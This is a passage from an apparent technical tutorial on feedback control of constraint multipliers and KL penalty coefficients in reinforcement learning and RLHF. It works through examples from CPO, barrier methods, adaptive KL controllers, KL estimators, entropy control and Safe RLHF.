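Many convergence proofs for the plain update concern a mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the policies from training. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. In the two-action example, a robot that draws its policy once has a one in four chance of getting a policy with a cost of 40.

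A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy that training actually delivers. Most methods with such a guarantee add regularization, for example a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. In the two-action example, the best policy for a given λ then plays A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((40λ − 6)/τ))

As λ rises, p falls smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. At τ = 1, p equals a quarter when λ is about 0.177, so the multiplier can settle at that value. The gain still has to suit the amount of regularization. If the policy fully adapts to each new λ, the plain update settles only when K_I is below τ/150. With a gain of 0.001, it settles at τ = 1 but keeps cycling at τ = 0.1, where p changes too steeply. In this example the limit alone determines p, so the bonus does not change the solution. With more actions or situations, the bonus usually does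 change it, so the designer has to keep τ small.

A KL penalty toward a reference policy has a similar effect. With KL coefficient β, the odds of playing A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((6 − 40λ)/β). If the reference policy plays A 1 per cent of the time and β is 2, the trained policy plays A only about 17 per cent of the time even at λ = 0. Its cost is then 6.7, which satisfies the constraint without any increase in λ. At β = 1 it would play A about 80 per cent of the time, and λ would have to rise to satisfy the constraint.

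The theory is improving quickly but remains far from deep reinforcement learning. In the last-iterate bound of Müller and colleagues, the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, compared with about 1/ε^3.5 for Lu and colleagues. Halving the error multiplies the first bound by 1,024 and the second by about 11. Both results apply to policies that store a separate set of probabilities for every state. Lu and colleagues also cover a simple class of parameterized policies, but not neural networks.

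### Violations that cancel

Theorists often measure learning by regret, the accumulated shortfall against the best feasible policy. They define a similar sum for the constraint, and there are two ways to calculate it:

weak regret = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong regret = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

In weak regret, a later safe policy cancels an earlier violation. The errors in one cycle of the two-action example are +30, −10, −10 and −10, so weak regret is zero after every cycle while strong regret grows by 30. Regret for the return follows the same pattern, since in each cycle A earns 4.5 more than the best feasible policy once and B earns 1.5 less three times. Strong regret for costs is the total violation that Stooke and colleagues measured, but calculated with true costs instead of noisy batch averages.

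Müller and colleagues showed on small random problems with five states and five actions that the unregularized method kept violating the constraint, even though its average error tended to zero. Raising the learning rate sped up the oscillations but did not make them smaller, because the policy and the multiplier used the same rate. Regularizing both the policy and the multiplier damped the oscillations.

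Müller and colleagues also proved that the regularized method's strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors. The share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed margin therefore tends to zero. But the bound is very loose. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a tenfold smaller share takes roughly 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the bound to the order of the square root of K, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as many episodes. In simulations, Müller and colleagues' method did much better than their bound, but they chose its settings by experiment instead of using the ones in the proof.

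### Trying to keep every update feasible

Other methods intervene before the policy crosses the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, which uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of nearby policies. It chooses the update with the highest predicted return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the KL divergence from the current policy small. If the measured cost is 20 and the limit is 25, CPO allows updates predicted to raise the cost by up to 5. It calculates a new multiplier for each update rather than keeping a running sum that can become outdated.

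The CPO paper proves that an ideal version of the update satisfies the constraint, but the practical algorithm only approximates that update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the guarantee as a bound on the worst violation at each update, and *ProSh* (2025) points out that the guarantee's accuracy depends heavily on taking small steps. CPO also relies on the same noisy cost measurements as a controller. If the limit is 25 and a policy with a true cost of 25 happens to measure 18, CPO allows the cost to rise by another 7.

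CPO requires extra computation, including a search for an acceptable step length, and needs a recovery procedure when no nearby policy is feasible. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids unsolvable updates by first improving the reward and then projecting the result toward the constraint. Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods performed as well as or better than CPO in the original Safety Gym comparison.

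Barrier methods add a penalty that grows without bound near the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, maximize

J + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

where t sets how sharply the barrier rises. The gradient is the same as with a multiplier of 1/(t(d − J_C)), so the penalty depends on the remaining allowance and needs no memory of past violations. The barrier also removes the cycling in the two-action example, because the logarithm makes one mixture strictly better than all others. The table gives that mixture's cost and return, and how often a batch of 20 episodes would show an average cost at or above the limit.

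| t | Average cost | Return | Batches at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 35% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 52% |

The best feasible return is 5.5, so the barrier reduces the return by exactly 1/t, which equals the upper bound that Liu and colleagues prove for one constraint. Raising t recovers the lost return but moves the policy so close to the limit that noise often makes the logarithm undefined. Stooke and colleagues raise the same objection and add that a randomly initialized policy may not be feasible. In the IPO experiments, the barrier achieved higher reward and lower constraint cost than CPO on three simulated robot tasks. It also did better than the plain update on two of them, though Liu and colleagues attribute the plain update's poor result on one of these to a bad initial setting.

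Milosevic and colleagues avoid the permanent loss of return by letting the barrier recede. Each update may use only a fixed fraction of the remaining allowance. With a fraction of one half and a limit of 25, a cost of 15 may rise to 20, then to 22.5, and so on toward the limit. If the policy is over the limit, the penalty applies until the update removes the whole excess. The method still depends on accurate predictions, and the designer must choose the fraction and the strength of the penalty.

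*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line, so the penalty remains defined above the limit. The penalty's slope never exceeds a chosen number τ. If one more unit of cost raises reward by more than τ, the penalty cannot keep the policy feasible, but a small τ leaves more of the allowed cost unused. The paper also states that its method's total violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by a positive amount that grows with training. This cannot hold for every task and starting policy, because when a Lagrangian method never exceeds the limit, its total violation is already zero.

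*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses another method to start the penalty while the policy is still inside the feasible region. It compares the limit with the sum of two averages, the ordinary average cost and an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. If all episodes cost the same, the penalty starts when the average cost reaches half the limit. It starts earlier if the most rewarding episodes also have high costs.

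On the Ant velocity task, this reduced the share of training updates that exceeded the limit from 38.7 per cent with the plain update to 6.7 per cent, with almost the same return. A version with a fixed threshold at half the limit exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates, so adapting the threshold also helped. λ changed about eleven times as much per update as with the plain update, so a steady cost does not require a smooth multiplier.

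The simplest precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. Müller and colleagues use this to eliminate small violations that otherwise occur in most episodes. In the two-action example, training with a limit of 8 reduces the best return from 5.5 to 5.2. But the multiplier still cycles between policies that cost 40 and 0, with the costly policy appearing one time in five instead of one in four. A stricter limit helps with small errors around the limit, but large swings need damping.

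### Before the first violation

Müller and colleagues point out that an agent cannot explore an unknown environment without violations unless it assumes something about that environment, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it. Suppose a robot has never entered a hazard. All its measured costs are zero, so the error is negative, the cost is not rising, and a controller with any combination of the three terms keeps λ at zero. Starting with a large λ would not help, because the policy update multiplies λ by an estimated cost gradient, and if every recorded cost is zero, the data don't show which actions to avoid. CPO and barrier methods have the same problem, since they also learn about costs from experience.

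Assumptions about the first policy and the size of each update can guarantee that some updates are safe. For example, if the first policy has a cost of 10, no update can raise the cost by more than 3, and the limit is 25, then the first five updates are safe. Later updates can be guaranteed safe only if the cost is measured accurately enough to show how far it is below the limit. Without such assumptions, the plain λ update still bounds the total excess over the limit as long as λ stays bounded, but this bound does not rule out a single bad episode.

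*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing multiplier methods with a hard safety filter, which checks each action and blocks or changes unsafe ones. Such a filter needs separate information about what is dangerous, such as a model of how the robot moves. The textbook adds that physical systems often need such safeguards both during training and after deployment.

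## Adjusting the KL penalty toward a target

A training program can measure how far one policy has moved from another at every update because it has both policies' probabilities, whereas a robot can't measure the cost of a hazard it has never entered. Developers of language models often use this divergence as feedback to adjust the KL coefficient β, which takes the place of λ.

"Adaptive KL penalty" can refer to either of two loops. One limits the size of each step by measuring the divergence from the policy just before the update, and the other controls total drift by measuring the divergence from the reference model.

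### Controlling each step

Schulman and colleagues described the step-limiting loop in 2017 as an alternative to clipping in PPO. Each update maximizes the estimated improvement minus β times the divergence

d = KL(π_old ‖ π)

averaged over the situations in the batch. Training then measures d and compares it with a target. If d is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles. If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. In between, β stays the same. Schulman and colleagues chose the numbers 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results did not depend much on them. The starting value matters little too, since four doublings correct a β that is 16 times too small.

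On the seven robot tasks, clipping scored 0.82 and the adaptive penalty scored 0.74 at its best target, 0.01 nats. The best fixed β scored 0.72, but with three runs per task, a difference of 0.02 means little. The adaptive penalty's worst score was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the fixed penalty, so adaptation may have made a poor setting less harmful.

The rule can also overshoot. If the penalty alone determined the length of a step, the length would be proportional to 1/β and the divergence to 1/β², so doubling β would cut the divergence to a quarter. A divergence of 1.6 times the target would then fall to 0.4 times the target, β would halve, and the divergence would return to 1.6 times the target. Schulman and colleagues saw large deviations from the target only occasionally, probably because each update takes a limited number of gradient steps, which restricts how far the policy can move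 regardless of β. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses this rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

Small steps can still add up to a large drift. The KL divergence between nearby policies grows with the square of the distance between them, so after ten steps of 0.01 nats each, the divergence from the starting policy is about 0.1 nats if the steps' directions are unrelated and about 1 nat if they all point the same way.

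### Controlling total drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. The reward for a response y was

r(y) − β[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

where r is the reward model's score. On average this equals the score minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref). The penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, because the human judges rated only style.

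Some experiments used a constant β. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. In other experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

One test had a target of 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 0.33 nats per token. A divergence of 8.8 nats gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1 per cent. Divergences of 10 and 80 nats both give e = 0.2 and raise β by 2 per cent. Since 1.02 to the power of 70 is about 4, β takes about 70 updates to increase fourfold, even when the excess is very large.

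| | PPO's adaptive penalty | Ziegler and colleagues' controller |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence measured from | The policy before the update | The reference model |
| What it controls | The size of one step | Total drift |
| β stays the same | Within a factor of 1.5 of the target | Only exactly at the target |
| Largest change in β per update | Doubling or halving | 2 per cent |
| Fastest fourfold increase | 2 updates | About 70 updates |

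The slow pace was acceptable because training ran for about 2,000 updates on the style tasks and 3,900 on summarization. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used the same controller with a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which reduces the minimum time for the penalty weight to quadruple to about 35 updates.

### Why the "proportional" rule integrates

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The change in β is indeed proportional to the error. In the terms used for λ, however, a proportional term makes the weight itself depend on the present error, and this rule does not. Taking logarithms gives

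log β_new = log β_old + log(1 + 0.1e) ≈ log β_old + 0.1e

After k updates, log β is therefore its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of the errors. This is integral control of log β, the counterpart of the plain multiplier update. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)), where α sets the speed of adjustment. This is also integral control, because log β is exactly a running sum of errors, apart from the bounds on β, although the paper calls it "smooth proportional control".

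The right β scales with the rewards, as the right λ does. But working in logarithms changes β by a percentage at each update, so the gain can stay the same when the rewards are rescaled, which is an advantage over the plain update of λ. Only the starting value needs to change, and the loop can correct a tenfold error in that value within about 116 updates.

Integral control also brings the familiar overshoot. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the best penalized score then has a divergence of

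KL = 1/(2β²)

so a target of 8 nats requires β = 0.25. Suppose training has settled at β = 0.18, where the divergence is 16 nats, and the controller is then switched on. Assume also that each update moves the divergence one twentieth of the way, on a logarithmic scale, toward the level that suits the current β.

After about 18 updates β reaches 0.25, but the policy is still adapting and the divergence is near 12.8 nats, so β keeps rising. When the divergence reaches 8 nats, after some 34 updates, β is about 0.33, roughly 30 per cent too high. The divergence then falls to about 6.5 nats before rising again. Near the target, the swings die out at a rate set by how fast the policy adapts, regardless of the gain, as in the earlier example with λ.

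### A target is not a limit

Under the plain multiplier update, λ can reach zero, so a policy that stays well within the limit trains for reward alone. The KL controller also lowers its weight, β, when the divergence is below the target, but it reduces β by a percentage each time, so β never reaches zero. The controller keeps weakening the penalty until the policy's divergence reaches the target.

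A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has a divergence of zero, so β falls from the start of every run. It falls by 2 per cent per update until the divergence is within 20 per cent of the target, and more slowly after that. After fifty updates at the full rate, β is at 36 per cent of its starting value, so a high starting value chosen as a precaution is mostly lost while the policy is still close to the reference model.

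A target suits Ziegler and colleagues' purpose because two models with the same divergence are easier to compare than one at 4 nats and another at 12. It also suits PPO's step size, because steps can be too short as well as too long.

A KL target makes less sense when drift is only a risk. If a policy earns nearly all the available reward at 3 nats, a controller with a target of 8 nats will keep lowering β until the policy drifts further, for little extra reward. If the policy never reaches 8 nats, β keeps falling. After 200 updates at the full rate, β is 57 times smaller and needs about as many updates to recover. This is windup on a logarithmic scale.

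A designer who wants a limit on drift could use the plain multiplier update with KL as the cost. But this would remove the penalty entirely when drift is below the limit, and the penalty also helps keep the text varied and coherent. Another option is to keep the multiplicative rule and add a floor for β. *PowerGenie* and *Beyond Importance Sampling* both have such floors. If the floor were the value the designer would otherwise have used as a fixed coefficient, the controller could raise β when drift is excessive and return it to that value afterwards, but never go below it. Either method would limit drift, which may or may not prevent overoptimization.

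### Reward falling during a run

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, used PPO to train a model with 125 million parameters on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. With Ziegler and colleagues' controller and a starting β of 0.05, the reward began to fall in the middle of the run. Without any KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than their own method, but with a much larger divergence.

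Zhu and colleagues explain that the policy had moved far from the original one, so the KL term grew until it dominated the reward. This fits a slow integrator, in which β falls while the policy is near the reference model, the weak penalty lets the policy drift past the target, and β then rises again when the divergence is already large. But they plotted only reward and divergence for this test, so β's role in the decline is a guess.

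The test was also a single run of a small model. In their main experiments, with three seeds per model, PPO became more stable as the models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled the divergence slightly better than their own method did. They saw some instability without the KL penalty as well. Most importantly, the test compared an adaptive penalty with no penalty, without a run at fixed β to show whether the adaptation or the penalty itself caused the decline.

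Fixed coefficients were already common by then. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, kept β constant. A fixed β avoids the controller's oscillations, but the final divergence then depends on the reward's scale, the length of training and chance.

### PID control of a KL range

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) adds more terms to the controller. Its model has 8 billion parameters and answers questions about images and videos using tools, for example to zoom in or track an object. Reinforcement learning has two stages, and both target a divergence of 0.15 nats per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20. The first stage measures divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The second adapts the model to new, unlabelled questions and measures divergence from a slowly moving average of the policy. Because that average follows the policy, the second stage can limit the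 speed of drift without limiting the total drift.

The rule is

β ← β[1 + K_P e + K_I I + K_D(e − previous e)]

where e is the divergence minus the target and I is the running sum of e. The gains are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Zhou smooths the measured divergence, keeps I between −5 and 5, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100.

The names of the gains are again misleading, because the bracket sets the change in log β. Adding up the changes turns each term into the next slower one:

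| Term in the rule | Effect on log β |
|---|---|
| "Proportional", K_P e | Integral |
| "Integral", K_I I | Sum of the running sums |
| "Derivative", K_D(e − previous e) | Proportional |

The "derivative" term therefore supplies the damping that a proportional term supplies for λ, and the "integral" term counteracts this damping. β can stay constant at the target only if e and I are both zero, and I returns to zero only when negative errors have cancelled the positive ones. After any period above the target, the divergence must therefore spend time below it, unless the clip on I has discarded part of the sum.

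Pixelis reports results with its controller but no data showing that it works better than simpler rules. During the second stage, the median divergence was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile was about 0.19, within the intended range. Accuracy rose from 73.0 to 76.5 per cent over 8,000 updates. Without KL control, the divergence exceeded 0.40 and accuracy collapsed, which is good evidence that the run needed some limit on drift.

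Zhou also states that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates, and that the controller's gains keep overshoot below 10 per cent, but gives no measurements for either statement and no comparison with a fixed β. Other parts of the method also affect drift. The second stage takes the majority answer among the model's attempts as correct, weighting votes by confidence, and skips the reward update when the vote is too uncertain. A variant with a simple majority vote reached a 95th-percentile divergence of 0.29. If both variants used the same controller, the weighted voting was responsible for much of the success in keeping the divergence in range.

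### Measuring the divergence

A controller for drift needs a measurement of KL(π ‖ π_ref). A language model can give far too many responses to add them all up, so training estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. The common estimators use the ratio w = π_ref(y)/π(y), usually for each token:

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½(log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

In the earlier example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.37 nats.

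| Estimator | If the policy gives the likely response | If it gives the unlikely response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

k1 and k3 are both correct on average, so the controller can use either as its measurement. k3 is never negative, and it is much less noisy than k1 when the two policies are close, but not in this example, where the policies are far apart.

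The same formulas also supply the penalty, but there a correct average is not enough, because training relies on the gradient, which depends on where the estimate is used. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting the estimate from the reward with adding it to the loss, the function that training minimizes. Training treats the estimate as a fixed number attached to the response in the first case and differentiates the formula in the second.

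Putting k1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL divergence on average, while putting it in the loss gives an average gradient of zero. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise to training without pulling the policy toward the reference model.

This would break a feedback loop. The controller would measure an excess and raise β by 2 per cent per update, doubling it every 35 updates, while the larger β only amplified the noise. Because the measurement would be correct, an engineer could not find the fault by checking the logged divergence for errors, and would have to notice that the divergence does not fall as β rises.

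k3 in the loss has yet another effect. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that its gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. That penalty mainly punishes the policy for abandoning responses that the reference model gives. A controller can still work with it, since both divergences are zero when the policies match, but it measures one quantity and penalizes another.

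k2 has the opposite combination of properties, a wrong value and a correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. It adds that the gradient of k2 also becomes biased when the responses come from an older version of the policy, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β. Putting k1 in the loss often made training unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores, relative to k3 in the loss, by 6 per cent on mathematics tests and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject.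 With the 8-billion-parameter model, the larger improvement was in mathematics.

k3 in the loss is not always stable either. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. There k3 occasionally produced enormous values, because w itself can be enormous, and these spikes derailed training. k2 stayed smooth.

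### Dropped, fixed and adaptive penalties in recent training

Much recent reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens one of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty. Some methods now have no KL term in their objective. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, popularized k3 in the loss, usually with a fixed β, while *Pixelis* and *PowerGenie* adapt β.

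The results of Shah and colleagues give a reason to keep the penalty weak. In both of their stable configurations, a lower β gave higher scores, and a higher β hurt performance even outside the training subject, where one might have expected the penalty to help by preserving what the reference model could already do.

Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized otherwise unstable training at lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. They also note that regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. They kept β constant within each run, so their results don't show whether an adaptive coefficient would do better. When a checker provides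 the reward, a controller that raises β whenever drift exceeds a target may hold back useful learning.

### Controlling entropy instead of drift

The KL divergence from the reference model is the sum of the average of log π and the average of −log π_ref. The first term is the negative of the policy's entropy, so a KL penalty also rewards variety, as Ziegler and colleagues observed. Some methods control the entropy directly, because a model with too little entropy gives nearly the same response every time and can no longer discover better ones, while too much makes the responses noisy.

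An older example is soft actor-critic, an algorithm mostly used for robots, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Its later version adjusts the weight on that bonus, called the temperature, to keep the average entropy at or above a chosen level. This adjustment is the plain multiplier update applied to a minimum instead of a maximum.

Entropy bonuses have worked less well for language models. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports weak or no gains and attributes this to a bias that grows with the number of possible tokens at each step, which can be in the hundreds of thousands.

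Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy by changing how much the model learns from good and bad responses. Learning from successes makes the chosen tokens more probable and tends to lower the entropy, while learning from failures tends to raise it. Their controller is

α = K_P(H − H_target) + K_I × (sum of earlier errors)

where H is the measured entropy. Training multiplies the weight of successful responses by 1 + α and that of failed ones by 1 − α, but only for tokens with a probability above 95 per cent. The gains are 1 and 0.01, and the target is 0.1. If the entropy is 0.05, the proportional term makes α equal to −0.05, so successes count 5 per cent less and failures 5 per cent more. If the error persists, the integral term needs 100 steps to add the same amount again.

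Unlike the KL controllers, this rule sets α rather than α's rate of change, so the rule's proportional and integral terms have their usual meaning. Here α can also be negative, which suits a quantity that can be too high or too low.

Yang and colleagues tested the controller on a model with 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. The table gives the average score over six test sets.

| Method | Trained on fresh responses | Trained on older responses |
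|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| AEC, another adaptive entropy method | 56.9% | – |
| Proportional term only | – | 52.2% |
| Proportional and integral terms | 58.7% | 54.7% |

When the responses were older, the proportional term alone did not bring the entropy to its target. Adding the integral term removed the error, as in the example of the car on the hill.

Yang and colleagues prove that the proportional term is enough with fresh responses. This is hard to reconcile with their experiment, in which GRPO's entropy kept falling on fresh responses too. If entropy falls when α is zero, holding it steady requires a nonzero α, and without an integral term the entropy has to stay off target to keep α nonzero. The proof could still hold if the downward pull on entropy fades as training goes on.

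Their results support preventing entropy collapse more clearly than holding entropy at an exact level. AEC kept entropy above the target instead of at it and still achieved about half the improvement over GRPO. People also have to choose the target by hand for each model and task, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training, and proposes adjusting PPO's clipping thresholds to do this. It found that even numerical precision affects how entropy changes. Feedback control is well suited to such disturbances because the controller can measure the entropy and correct it without a model of what changed it.

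## Learned safety costs in language-model fine-tuning

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference model, but the reference model may also give harmful answers. Limiting harm directly requires a harm score for each response, and a program cannot compute that score by counting, as it can with steps inside a hazard. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on human judgments to predict the score, then used its predictions as the cost in a constrained problem. They describe this as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with training from human feedback.

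### Safe RLHF step by step

The labelling follows the scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers. Workers first label each answer, marking it safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They then rank several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime can rank last for helpfulness and first for harmlessness. Pairs of workers agreed on helpfulness 69.0 per cent of the time and on harmlessness 66.5 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

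The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimizing

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A cost needs a fixed zero because training compares it with a limit. The cost model C therefore minimizes the same kind of loss on the harmlessness rankings plus a term −log σ(sC) for each response, where s is +1 if the workers marked the response harmful and −1 if safe. The added term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted 4.7 per cent probability of harm.

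Dai and colleagues first write the constraint for every possible response, then replace it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. The policy maximizes the average reward score while the average cost score J_C stays at or below a limit d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

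where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores and α is 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later.

This is gradient ascent on ln λ, which keeps λ positive without clipping. Unlike in the plain multiplier update, the percentage change in λ is proportional to λ. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, one update raises λ by 0.8 per cent at λ = 0.1, by 8 per cent at λ = 1 and by 49 per cent at λ = 5. For small steps, the rule subtracts α times the excess from 1/λ, so it is integral control of 1/λ. A constant excess of 2 would take λ from 1 to about 4 in ten updates and past 60 in fourteen, so λ needs a cap when violations last. λ falls slowly when it is already small. With the cost 1 unit under the limit, λ takes about 25 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 and 100 to fall from 1 to 0.2, and an excess of 1 unit takes as long to raise it back to 1.

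Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, they generated new responses, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, for example by asking it to play a role, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. These repeated rounds matter as much as λ does, because λ can respond only to harm that the prompts provoke and the cost model detects.

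The workers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the final model after three rounds. Human judges also preferred the final model for helpfulness. These results reflect the whole procedure, including the new data, so they don't show how much the adjustable multiplier contributed.

### The comparison with fixed weights

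Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and compared them with the first round of Safe RLHF, which adjusted the weight, λ, during training. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In the Safe RLHF run, λ fell once the cost was within the limit.

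With a KL penalty, each fixed λ has exactly one best policy, so training long enough with the right fixed λ should lead to the same policy as adjusting λ. The advantage of adjusting it must therefore come from how λ changes during an incomplete run, from the gaps between the seven fixed weights, or from chance. Spoor and colleagues saw something similar in robots, where an adjusted multiplier beat a supposedly optimal fixed one because it let the policy learn the task first.

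*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports better helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF from the same starting model, and criticizes Safe RLHF as complex, unstable and prone to harmless but unhelpful answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images. Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models, called Beaver, have stayed in use longer than its policy. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses them both to train its policy and to evaluate it, so the evaluation can't reveal errors that also affected the training.

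### How the loop differs from a robot's

A language-model run has fewer updates, and each takes more compute. One training cycle in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) took 232 to 240 GPU-hours, so finding good gains by repeated runs takes a lot of compute. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adjusted the multiplier λ over only 20 training steps with a batch size of 16, starting from a policy already trained at λ = 2. It trained the policy directly on preference pairs instead of using reinforcement learning. The plotted λ rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell. One oscillation took 29 iterations in the earlier worked example, so a 20-step run may be too short to tell whether the loop is stable.

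The zero point of the learned cost is also uncertain, even with labels to fix it. Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings outweigh the labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten pairs but only five labels. In their example, this raises a safe response's score to +0.1, when it should be below zero. However, Dai and colleagues' published loss includes two label terms for every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of pairs. Repeating the example with equal numbers of pairs and labels gives the safe response a score of −0.45.

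On 1,000 labelled responses, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 harmful ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. That is 58 per cent accuracy, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85 and 96 per cent for their cost models. The example scores that Pandit and colleagues print for the model lie between 0.68 and 0.84, which suggests a rescaled output, so the two teams may have used different thresholds to separate safe from harmful responses. Shifting the cost model's zero point has the same effect as changing the constraint limit, and the controller would enforce the changed limit in the same way.

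A policy can also satisfy a limit on the average score across prompts while a minority of its responses are harmful. If 95 per cent of responses score −4 and 5 per cent score +10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies a limit of −3. The policy could even give more harmful answers and stay within the limit by lowering the scores of its refusals. A robot's hazard count can't go below zero, so each safe episode can offset hazards in other episodes only by an amount up to the limit.

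One response is to require more certainty about the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, as replacing the constraint on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. HC-RLHF builds on the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm releases a solution only if the solution passes a statistical test on separate data. Suppose a policy's cost averages −3.1 on 1,000 test prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is then about −2.9, so the policy fails a limit of −3 even though its measured average passes. The test guards against a lucky sample, but not against a wrong cost model or a minority of harmful responses when the true average is low enough.

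Another response is to constrain every training example, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from given responses. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a single fixed penalty was far too heavy for refusals on safe prompts and too light on unsafe ones. With a separate constraint on each example, the model refused 99.8 per cent of unsafe prompts and diverged by only 0.15 from the original model. A competing method, Safe-DPO, reached a divergence of 2.69 at one setting and won only 15.7 per cent of comparisons on a general instruction-following test, against 45.0 per cent for the constrained model.

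### Two weights on one policy

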